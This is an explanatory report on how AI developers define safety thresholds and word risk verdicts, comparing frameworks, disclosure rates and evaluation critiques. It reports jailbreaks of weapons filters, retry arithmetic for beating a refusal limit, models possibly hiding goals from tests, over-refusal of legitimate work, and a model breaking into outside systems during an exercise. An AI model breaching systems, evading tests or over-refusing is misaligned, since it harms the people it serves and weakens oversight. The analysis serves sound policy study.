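"100% of students" is a precise claim. It could have been verified against the school's records, but *U.S. News* had relied on the school to report its own data. Anyone could confirm that *U.S. News* had ranked Temple first, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that someone had checked the data. Readers of an AI safety report can make the same mistake if they confirm that a developer has quoted a test score correctly and assume that someone has also checked the test.

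### How people read "unlikely"

None of this research shows what happens when a number replaces an adjective. Psychologists have studied that for decades, usually by asking people what probability a word stands for.

In 1951 the office that wrote the CIA's intelligence estimates warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who ran the office, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Readers are unlikely to interpret such a phrase more consistently than the people who chose it.

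Readers also tend to take words for small risks to mean a higher risk than the writer intended. In 2004 Peter Knapp and colleagues asked 120 heart patients about the side effects of statins, a common type of cholesterol drug. Patients who read that inflammation of the pancreas was "rare" put the chance at 18% on average. Those who read the actual figure, 0.04%, put it at about 2%. Giving the figure removed most of the error, though the estimate was still 50 times too high.

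In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested how ordinary readers in 24 countries interpreted the probability words in reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel assigns each word a range, so "very unlikely" means a chance below 10% and "likely" means one above 66%. Readers interpreted the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the official ones when the range appeared in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", than when it appeared in a table of definitions.

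The climate results suggest that a safety framework is a poor place to define the terms used in a system card, even if the definitions are excellent. Few readers will look them up, and those who know a definition may still read the word as they normally would.

The same results also complicate the case for numbers. If people read "rare" as 18%, an adjective may alarm them more than the evidence warrants, and a number would then mostly correct false alarm instead of false reassurance. But the average can hide the fact that some readers overestimate a risk while others underestimate it. Suppose a developer privately puts a risk at 5% and calls it "very unlikely", and four readers take this to mean 1%, 2%, 20% and 35%. Their average is 14.5%, nearly three times the developer's own estimate, yet two of the four are still falsely reassured, and "about 5%" would help all of them.

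The readers in these studies also had little reason to suspect that the source wanted to play down the risk. Readers who distrust an AI developer may take "very unlikely" to mean a much higher probability than readers who like its products do, which would widen the range of interpretations further.

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how disclosing uncertainty about a number affects people's trust in the number and its source. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Some readers saw an estimate on its own, others saw it with a numeric range, and others read in words that it was uncertain. The range lowered trust only slightly. Verbal statements lowered it more, though the effect was still small. Fear of losing the public's trust is therefore a weak reason for developers to leave out a range.

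This kind of range reflects real uncertainty, unlike the intervals in the Munich experiment. Readers of a safety report often can't tell the two apart unless the developer explains how it arrived at the range.

### Which of these results apply to AI?

A chemist can measure the fat in a bottle of salad dressing in an afternoon, and a company's accounts will show whether its manager's forecast was right. Someone with access can likewise check the number of failures reported from an AI test. The evidence from food labels is therefore most relevant to rules about reporting test results, provided someone checks the results.

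A catastrophe probability has no such check. Forecasts of common events can be judged as a group. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 30 of them, the forecaster understated the chance of rain. No developer will have 100 comparable catastrophe forecasts to check against outcomes, so a developer that consistently understates the risk could do so for years without anyone noticing.

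The research on words and numbers applies to both kinds of statement, because it is about whether readers understand what the author believes. They understand this better from "about 1%" than from "low", even if nobody can check whether 1% is right. A number can therefore reduce misleading reassurance if the author is honest, but it may make a false claim more convincing if the author is not.

Market pressure is also likely to be weaker for AI. A label on a fatty salad dressing warns the buyer, who bears most of the risk by eating it. Much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who had never used the model, and customers who feel safe enough may keep buying it. Golan and colleagues observe that mandatory food labels are usually better at giving buyers missing information than at addressing harm to others.

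Shoppers can compare the fat content on salad dressing labels because regulators define what counts as fat and set the serving size. If each producer chose its own serving size, "5 grams per serving" could be exact and true but would be almost useless for comparing two dressings. AI developers, by contrast, mostly choose their own tests and thresholds.

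## How precisely do AI developers define their safety thresholds?

The hypothetical developer of Heron set its limit at 10% of 400 attempts, but readers can't tell from that number alone why 10% would be safe and 11% would not, or what the developer would do at 11%. They need to know both before they can be much reassured by "below our threshold".

### From a tolerable risk to a decision

*Risk tolerance* is the largest probability and severity of harm that a developer says it will accept. Heron's developer might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model helps someone kill more than 1,000 people. It would then need to identify which ability would push the risk past that point, such as guiding a person with basic training through making a toxic gas. Next, it would need a test result that indicates this ability, for instance usable help in 10% of attempts by skilled testers.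 Finally, it would need to commit to an action, such as withholding the model until filters bring that rate below 0.1%.

Without a tolerance, nobody can tell whether the 10% limit is strict or lax. If the developer names the ability but no test result, it has to decide case by case whether a model has reached the threshold. If it doesn't commit to any action, it may change nothing when a model crosses the threshold.

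Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, grade frameworks against a similar chain drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also want developers to leave a margin below each threshold in case dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly, and to pause if they cannot get safeguards working in time. They argue that a developer without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't see that level or notice when it rises.

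All 12 developers in the study scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) also notes the lack of quantitative risk thresholds.

### Five developers on one danger

Five large developers have written rules about models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's wording below is from its current policy. The other entries are from 2025 editions, and developers revise these documents often.

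| Developer and edition | Whom the model might help | What counts as too much help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background | The model can "significantly help" them make and use a weapon |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with basic relevant training | "Meaningful" help beyond what tools available in 2021 could give |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at "severe" scale |
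| Meta, February 2025 | People with low or moderate skill | The model would "uniquely enable" an attack |
| xAI, August 2025 | Anyone who asks | The model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted queries |

Honest experts could disagree about what is "significant", "meaningful" or "severe". Meta's wording may be the most permissive, because a model that made an attack ten times easier would not "uniquely enable" it if a determined person could already have carried it out without the model. Only xAI gives a count, but this measures how often the model answers rather than how much the answers would help.

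Developers also only loosely connect the dangers they describe to specific tests. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that no developer had published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, so readers cannot infer from any of these thresholds how much risk the developer accepts.

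OpenAI has since written a *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has a section on deciding whether to accept a risk, and it has separate tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

### Two sets of grades

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. One researcher initially scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others reviewed every score. The results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best provision from any developer on each criterion would have scored 54%. Most developers could therefore improve a lot by copying their competitors, but they would still fall far short of the standard the researchers took from older industries.

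The study acknowledges its limits. It graded only the frameworks, so a developer with strict but undocumented practices would score badly. It also gave credit for having a process without judging its quality. SaferAI, where most of the authors work, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, using evidence collected up to June 3. The institute published only the average of the experts' grades.

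| Developer | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Stelling and colleagues, risk analysis | Future of Life Institute, safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D |

The two assessments agree fairly well on the order, but they aren't fully independent, because the index divides safety frameworks into the same four parts as Stelling and colleagues do. Stelling and colleagues also graded an earlier edition of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, while the institute's panel graded the company after its February 2026 rewrite. The panel urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

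In the earlier study, xAI scored the same as Anthropic on risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, possibly because a developer could earn points for stating a limit however easy it was to meet. The institute's panel was much less impressed with xAI, giving it a D, only slightly better than the D- it gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had published no framework.

### How demanding are xAI's numbers?

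In August 2025, xAI published a framework with "quantitative thresholds" that it "may utilize" to manage risk (xAI, 2025). Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and be dishonest in fewer than half of its answers on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own earlier answers when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. The December 2025 edition again promised quantitative thresholds (xAI, 2025), and a further edition took effect on June 30, 2026 (xAI, 2026).

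The limit on restricted queries sounds strict, but attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who rephrased a question 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting an answer:

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51

Real attempts are not independent, and a model might refuse some questions every time. But a model that always answered the most dangerous 4% of questions and refused the rest would also meet a 5% limit on answers. The limit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions the model answers and how much a person could do with the answers.

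xAI's limit on dishonesty is weaker still, since a model could lie in 49% of its answers on the MASK benchmark and pass. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK also has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger the limit is supposed to address. When xAI released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, it wrote that the model's MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the framework contained no such exception.

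xAI had also considered stricter wording. According to Stelling and colleagues, an earlier draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published a month later, no longer contained them. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but outsiders could only notice the change because the draft had been exact.

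The Future of Life Institute's main complaint is that it found no procedure connecting a breach of a threshold to a decision about release, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

The company, which now also publishes as SpaceXAI, considers it as serious a risk for a model to refuse legitimate biological work as to help with a malicious project. Refusals can do harm, for example by slowing down people who monitor outbreaks. But the company doesn't state how large it thinks either risk is, so the comparison doesn't define how much risk it would tolerate.

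### How would one measure a doubling of AI progress?

Anthropic's most quantitative threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If progress accelerates enough, all the other dangers could arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI capabilities improve at double the usual rate and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

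"Double" means two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. A year of doubled progress would therefore bring a factor of about 81 (9 × 9).

The rate has to be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. It also has to be double the fastest rate the company observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. And the trend has to look likely to accelerate further if it continues.

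Measuring any of this requires a scale for capability. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used this index in an 11-week investigation of the company and estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Even with access to internal data, METR could not tell from this measure whether the rate had doubled. The index also covers only tasks that people can test easily, and a 10-point rise at the top of the scale may not represent the same amount of progress as one lower down.

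The answer also depends on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 after METR included recent internal models. An outsider able to test only released models would have reached the lower figure.

The threshold also depends on how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR's best guess is about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, which alone would bring the rate to 1.72 times the earlier one. Anthropic requires only that a doubling be plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation, not that AI double the rate on its own. It is unclear whether a fifth of the increase would count as substantial. Readers also cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence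 that METR found most informative, as METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Simpler measures, such as the share of work an AI leads, don't directly measure how much it speeds up research. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies*, 2026). If all the work took place in sequence and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before, the work would still take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The real effect could be larger, since people do most of the remaining work together with Claude.

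Employees' impressions of their own productivity match the threshold's definition even less closely. In METR's informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR's central estimate was that progress had less than doubled, which supports Anthropic's warning that progress does not necessarily double when productivity does.

Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in capabilities. In July it addressed the case where progress would have slowed to half its normal rate without AI, but AI doubles it and so keeps it steady. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed in that case, because the overall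 pace isn't accelerating. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The definition also lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects but hasn't observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so on November 10, when it told investors that it had met the threshold on the basis of future models. Acting on an expectation can give earlier warning, because benchmarks only show a speed-up after the research has happened. But readers can't check an expectation as they can check a score, and Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

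Anthropic's policy has plans for what to do once it meets the threshold, including ambitious security research and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for threats. But in the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

### How Anthropic loosened its commitments

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, contained several exact rules. Its tests had to leave a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and the danger level. Testers had to use 1% of a model's computing budget for elicitation, and the company had to repeat the tests every three months. GovAI notes that Anthropic also committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

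After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance. One round of tests had been three days late, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques. The three-day delay could be called a breach only because the rules were precise.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months and replaced the buffer and the elicitation budget with general requirements. It argued that frequent deadlines had taken time away from better testing, and that the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise buffer. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required staff to make a case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

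In May 2025, the month it first activated its security standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. It reasoned that the main danger from weapons knowledge lay in many users getting around a model's safeguards, not in a few employees stealing the model.

The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic had previously committed to bringing its own models' risk down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In version 3 it separated what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and turned many requirements into public goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives several reasons:

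- Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but tests could not establish whether they had passed them.
- Governments had been slow to act, so Anthropic could not count on help with the hardest safeguards.
- Some later safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND, a research organization, had described the strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

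Anthropic still promises to delay development in certain circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would then delay until it could show that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It makes a similar promise if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. It would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

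The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or voiding their pledges to pause unilaterally, a pattern they called "moving goalpost". They want Anthropic to reverse its change. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier editions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

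Karnofsky is right that the old promise, which had exceptions, was less binding than many people thought. But a promise can influence a company that is free to break it. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better safeguards, including the filters that block content about chemical and biological weapons, because it treated these safeguards as requirements for launching a model. Goals may not put the same pressure on a company as requirements do.

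Anthropic at least keeps a public log of these changes and its reasons for them. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in the industry had weakened without clear justification, which makes it hard to tell whether a company is sensibly correcting a commitment or backing away from it.

### When the baseline moves

Thresholds can also weaken without any change in their wording. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it raises the success rate of cyberattacks by 10 percentage points over what hackers can achieve with existing tools. At first, 10% of attacks succeed. Each new model raises the rate by 8 points and then becomes one of the existing tools. After five releases, half of all attacks succeed, but no model has crossed the threshold.

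This problem especially affects cyber thresholds because attackers quickly adopt new tools, including those released by other developers. Stelling and colleagues object similarly to frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, since standards could then decline across the industry.

A fixed baseline prevents this. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic measures how much a model helps relative to a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI similarly used the tools of 2021 as its baseline. But an ordinary model will eventually cross a fixed threshold even if it adds nothing to what criminals can already download, and withholding it would then achieve little.

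Developers could report both the total increase since a fixed date and the part that the new model adds, rather than choosing between the two. Anthropic's policy partly does this by committing the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If the argument that a model adds little plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

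### Why a developer might prefer words

Anthropic's difficulty in testing for biological risk is a good argument against setting a numerical threshold too early. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so these tests can no longer show that the risk is low. They don't show that it is high either, because a model may answer questions about viruses well without being much help in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. If Anthropic had set a score on the quick tests as its threshold in 2023, its models might have crossed it without anyone knowing whether they were dangerous.

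A fixed test can also miss a new danger, and a developer can game the test by training its model on the questions or by putting less effort into elicitation.

Verbal thresholds are even easier to manipulate than numerical ones. If a company decides for itself whether help is "significant", it can raise its standard after seeing the results, and nobody outside can prove it. Changing a published number leaves evidence, as it did when xAI changed one from its draft.

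A threshold can also be fairly precise without a test score. Stelling and colleagues accept a described scenario as a qualitative risk tolerance. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19, and to a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. To meet it, the model would have to replace expertise that only hundreds of people have. Biologists might still disagree about whether a model meets this description, but it is much clearer than "significant help" alone would be.

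Developers can also use a number to trigger closer scrutiny rather than a final decision. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently into a *checkpoint*, which prompted more tests and faster work on safeguards but did not automatically require those safeguards. In its current policy, Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might also be sensible for automated research. If such a number were too low, the developer would lose some time on extra testing but would not have to withhold a safe model.

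## Do published safety reports support their reassurances?

A threshold can reassure readers only if the developer also publishes a result to compare with it. For most Chinese models, at least, outsiders cannot find one.

### How often do developers publish anything?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The firm found model-specific safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), according to The Indian Express. Nine of those models had results public by launch, so the first users of the other 22 had to decide whether to use them without that information. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

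SemiAnalysis counted specific findings, for example on harmful output, privacy or resistance to *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but not general claims that a company had tested its model. It also did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). A company that released a model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest would score one in eight, although readers could learn something about the other seven from those tests. The 3.6% may make these companies look more secretive than they are, and they may have run tests they did not publish. But SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. It gave no comparable figure for US developers, so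 its count cannot show which country's companies are more open.

Readers can infer little from a company's silence when almost every company is silent. Suppose model quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and only the best 3.6% of models have disclosed results. The rest then average 48.2, close to the overall average of 50. In the standard disclosure model, this could not last, because a company whose model rates 60 would gain by disclosing. In practice, customers may not be asking for results, or companies may have other reasons not to disclose them.

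State control of disclosure is one reason the public may not see everything a developer finds. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes how the developer Z.ai published a list of security holes that its model GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it. Z.ai now promises to publish future findings through state databases. China also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so officials may know things that the public does not.

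Published results can also be hard to connect to a specific model. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has found high risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymized most of the results. A customer who reads that one of 15 models failed a test can't tell which one to avoid.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a broader measure that scored 13 companies, including American and Chinese ones, on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to energy use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators, several of which the researchers made stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own transparency report,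 down from 74% a year earlier.

IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share no information about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them. That claim seems too strong for xAI if company policies count as information, because xAI had published its safety framework a few months earlier.

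The index also shows why a published result may not be enough. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish results from tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from training on the same questions.

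### From a test score to "very low"

Anthropic gave enough detail in its February 2026 Risk Report for readers to trace a verdict back to its evidence. One of the dangers it covers is that AI could automate research, including AI research, so quickly that it upsets the balance of power or gets out of control. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe of this kind "very low". It listed five pieces of evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time:

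- The model solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard programming problems.
- It got the top score, or close to it, on most of one internal set of research tasks.
- It scored 0.613 on another set. Anthropic had chosen 0.6 as the score above which it could no longer rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher.
- None of 16 technical staff thought the model could replace such a researcher.
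- Anthropic's best estimate was that its models had been improving at a steady rate for about a year, but it had "low confidence" in this.

The test scores do little to support the verdict. Anthropic did not say what score on the programming problems would be worrying. A test on which the model gets nearly everything right cannot show what the model is unable to do. The score of 0.613 is just on the wrong side of the limit, which the person who designed the tests set by their own judgment.

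Anthropic surveyed 16 people on whether, with better tools, the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None said yes. That result is precise, but someone who put the chance at 40% would have answered no, so all 16 could have thought the chance was substantial. Their reasons are more informative than the count. They said the model could not manage a week of loosely defined work by itself and did not know enough about the organization to set priorities.

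Part of Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable, because the danger it describes involves replacing whole teams of top researchers, which is much harder than replacing one beginner. A model that can't replace a beginner can't replace those teams either. A score slightly above the limit for a beginner therefore doesn't signal imminent catastrophe.

But Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also cover AI that would "otherwise dramatically accelerate" research without fully automating it. A model could do that without being able to replace anyone. For such a model, the most relevant evidence is the pace of improvement, about which Anthropic had little confidence, and the staff's estimates of how much the model raised their productivity. Those estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the usual output.

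Later evidence makes the estimate of steady progress look doubtful. After an investigation in the autumn, METR put progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and in November Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research. Anthropic could not have seen most of this evidence in February, and it reworded the threshold between February and November. Meeting the threshold also doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely. Still, someone who read "very low" in February as a statement about all of 2026 would have been relying on evidence that covered only the current model at the time, and Anthropic had written that it considered the risk low "for the time being".

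METR's reviewers also saw the passages that Anthropic redacted from this part of the report, but other readers have to judge the verdict mostly from the five items above.

### What does "very low" mean here?

Anthropic does explain which risks its verdicts cover. Each verdict applies both to the risk that its models add to the risk from other developers' models and to the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Including the second risk is useful because a company could otherwise call its contribution small only because its competitors were just as dangerous.

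Neither the summary nor the verdicts give a probability or a time period. It is also unclear whether "very low" describes the probability of a catastrophe or that probability multiplied by the harm. The difference matters for automated research, where Anthropic thinks the harm could be several times that of any other danger in the report. The company writes that its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. That is a good reason not to publish a single number, but Anthropic could still have published the range of their estimates.

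The report is more exact about some other words. Anthropic gives an increase of at least 50% as an example of a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a catastrophe. Readers would still need to know the original likelihood, since a 50% increase could take it from 1% to 1.5% or from 20% to 30%.

Comparing the verdicts with one another doesn't help much either. These are three of the dangers in the report, each with one test for which Anthropic stated a limit:

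| Danger | Verdict | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | "Very low" | Below 0.6 on research tasks | 0.613 |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Below 2.8 times the score of people without the model | 2.53 times |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | At least 1.8 critical failures in experts' plans | 5.6 failures |

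The most reassuring verdict is for the risk where the model exceeded the test's threshold, and the least reassuring is for the risk where it stayed furthest below. This mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, because on novel weapons the model did better than human experts in several other tests, and Anthropic had not yet worked out which kinds of help would matter most. But it shows that the verdicts depend heavily on judgments that readers cannot reconstruct from the scores.

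One forecast in the report is much easier to check. Anthropic had predicted that effective, publicly known jailbreaks for its weapons filters would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That allows at most 73 days a year, so an outsider who kept finding such jailbreaks online could show the forecast was wrong. In February Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such day in more than six months. It also admitted that it had taken longer than hoped to fix the jailbreaks it found privately, but it did not give the number of days.

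Anthropic used a vaguer word for a similar problem. It wrote that it would consider periods when the filters were down and the model answered harmful requests worse than a public jailbreak, and that it expected such periods to be "rare". In August it disclosed the eleven-month gap in the filters for its contractors. A single gap might still count as rare however long it lasted, but eleven months would have exceeded a limit of one day in five.

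### When vague words are a warning

Imprecise language doesn't always reassure. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it gave people two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People without Claude scored 25%, and those with it scored 63%, 2.53 times as much. All the plans contained critical failures.

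Since the limit was 2.8 times, Anthropic could truthfully have written that Opus 4 was below it. Instead, it said it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for stronger safeguards, and put them in place. The vague phrase was a better guide than the number would have been, because the score had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. At the upper end, 76%, people with Opus 4 would have scored about three times as much as those without it, which is above the limit.

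Taken literally, "cannot rule out" tells readers very little, because it is true of a dangerous model and of a harmless one that nobody has tested properly. The statement becomes more credible when the company acts on it in a way that hurts its own business, since a company that wanted only to look cautious could do something less disruptive. Filters for biological content, for example, get in the way of legitimate customers, which is why Anthropic let one large life sciences company exempt up to 10,000 users.

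In early 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. That July, it applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the product had reached that level.

A company's warning that its model may be dangerously capable can attract investors as well as alarm officials. The company's safeguards are better evidence of concern than the warning, since a company that only wanted to boast would have no reason to restrict its product.

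### The critique of 2025

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman argued that the companies published scores and verdicts but usually did not explain how they reached the verdicts from the scores.

OpenAI, for instance, published four biology tests of its model o3. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three, yet OpenAI concluded that it fell just short of the danger threshold. Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro and published six multiple-choice results without human scores for comparison. For one set of simulated network attacks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did better than an earlier model, which had already succeeded in two out of three.

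Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies were not eliciting their models' full capabilities. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He adds that Meta was right that its model was not dangerous, but for a bad reason. Google DeepMind raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts instead of one. Extra attempts alone would be expected to produce roughly that increase, since a model that succeeds 15% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. Both scores can be true, but a reader who sees only 0.15 will probably underestimate what a user who keeps trying could achieve.

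A commenter on the post defended the high limits that Stein-Perlman had criticized. The commenter argued that the tests don't measure whether a model can keep track of a long project or learn as it works, so a high score doesn't show that the model would be much help in practice. The commenter also wondered why, in that case, Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as potentially dangerous but not Sonnet 4. The argument is a fair reason not to treat every high score as a sign of danger, but a company that accepts it can't also use the same tests to show that its model is safe, unless the model scores low on them.

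Stein-Perlman wrote about models that are now well over a year old. At the time, the companies argued mainly that their models were too weak to be dangerous in biology. By August 2025, when the follow-up post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* appeared, they argued mainly that their safeguards would prevent people from misusing the models.

Anthropic's February report answers some of the criticism. Anthropic acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about how useful its models would be to an attacker, and does not claim that strong biology scores show they are safe. It explains that nobody knows how skilled the attackers would be, that experts disagree about how much hands-on experience matters, and that it has to test the models on harmless tasks that only resemble the dangerous ones. It bases its verdict largely on its filters and on how quickly it can respond to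 jailbreaks.

Readers may find this argument more honest but harder to check. A company can publish a model's score on a virology test without much danger, but a full description of its filters could help people get around them. Anthropic listed seven ways, besides publicly known jailbreaks, that an attacker might get help from its models. It redacted one of them entirely, along with a section on its safeguards.

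Some old gaps also remain. Anthropic did not repeat the weapons-planning trial with Opus 4.6, so the 2.53 in the table comes from Opus 4, released the previous year. It reserves such expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the stricter safeguards. That makes sense for choosing safeguards, since Opus 4.6 would get the stricter ones anyway. But readers have no current estimate of how much the best model would help with weapons planning if the safeguards failed.

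### Did the break-ins contradict the ratings?

In February Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". It argued that its training was unlikely to give a model lasting dangerous goals and that its tests had found none. It also argued that the model was not capable enough to hide such goals from the tests or to do much harm while people were monitoring it. Anthropic warned that the risk could rise substantially if any of these points changed.

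The four break-ins it later disclosed were not catastrophes, so they cannot directly show that the rating was wrong. But they are some evidence about the argument for that rating.

In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems during a security exercise, and Anthropic discovered this only in August. In February, still unaware of the break-in, the company argued that if earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals, it would probably have noticed warning signs. The incident doesn't disprove this, since it involved a different model with no apparent goal beyond its task. But if Anthropic could overlook a break-in during its own tests for seven months, the absence of warning signs was weaker evidence than it seemed.

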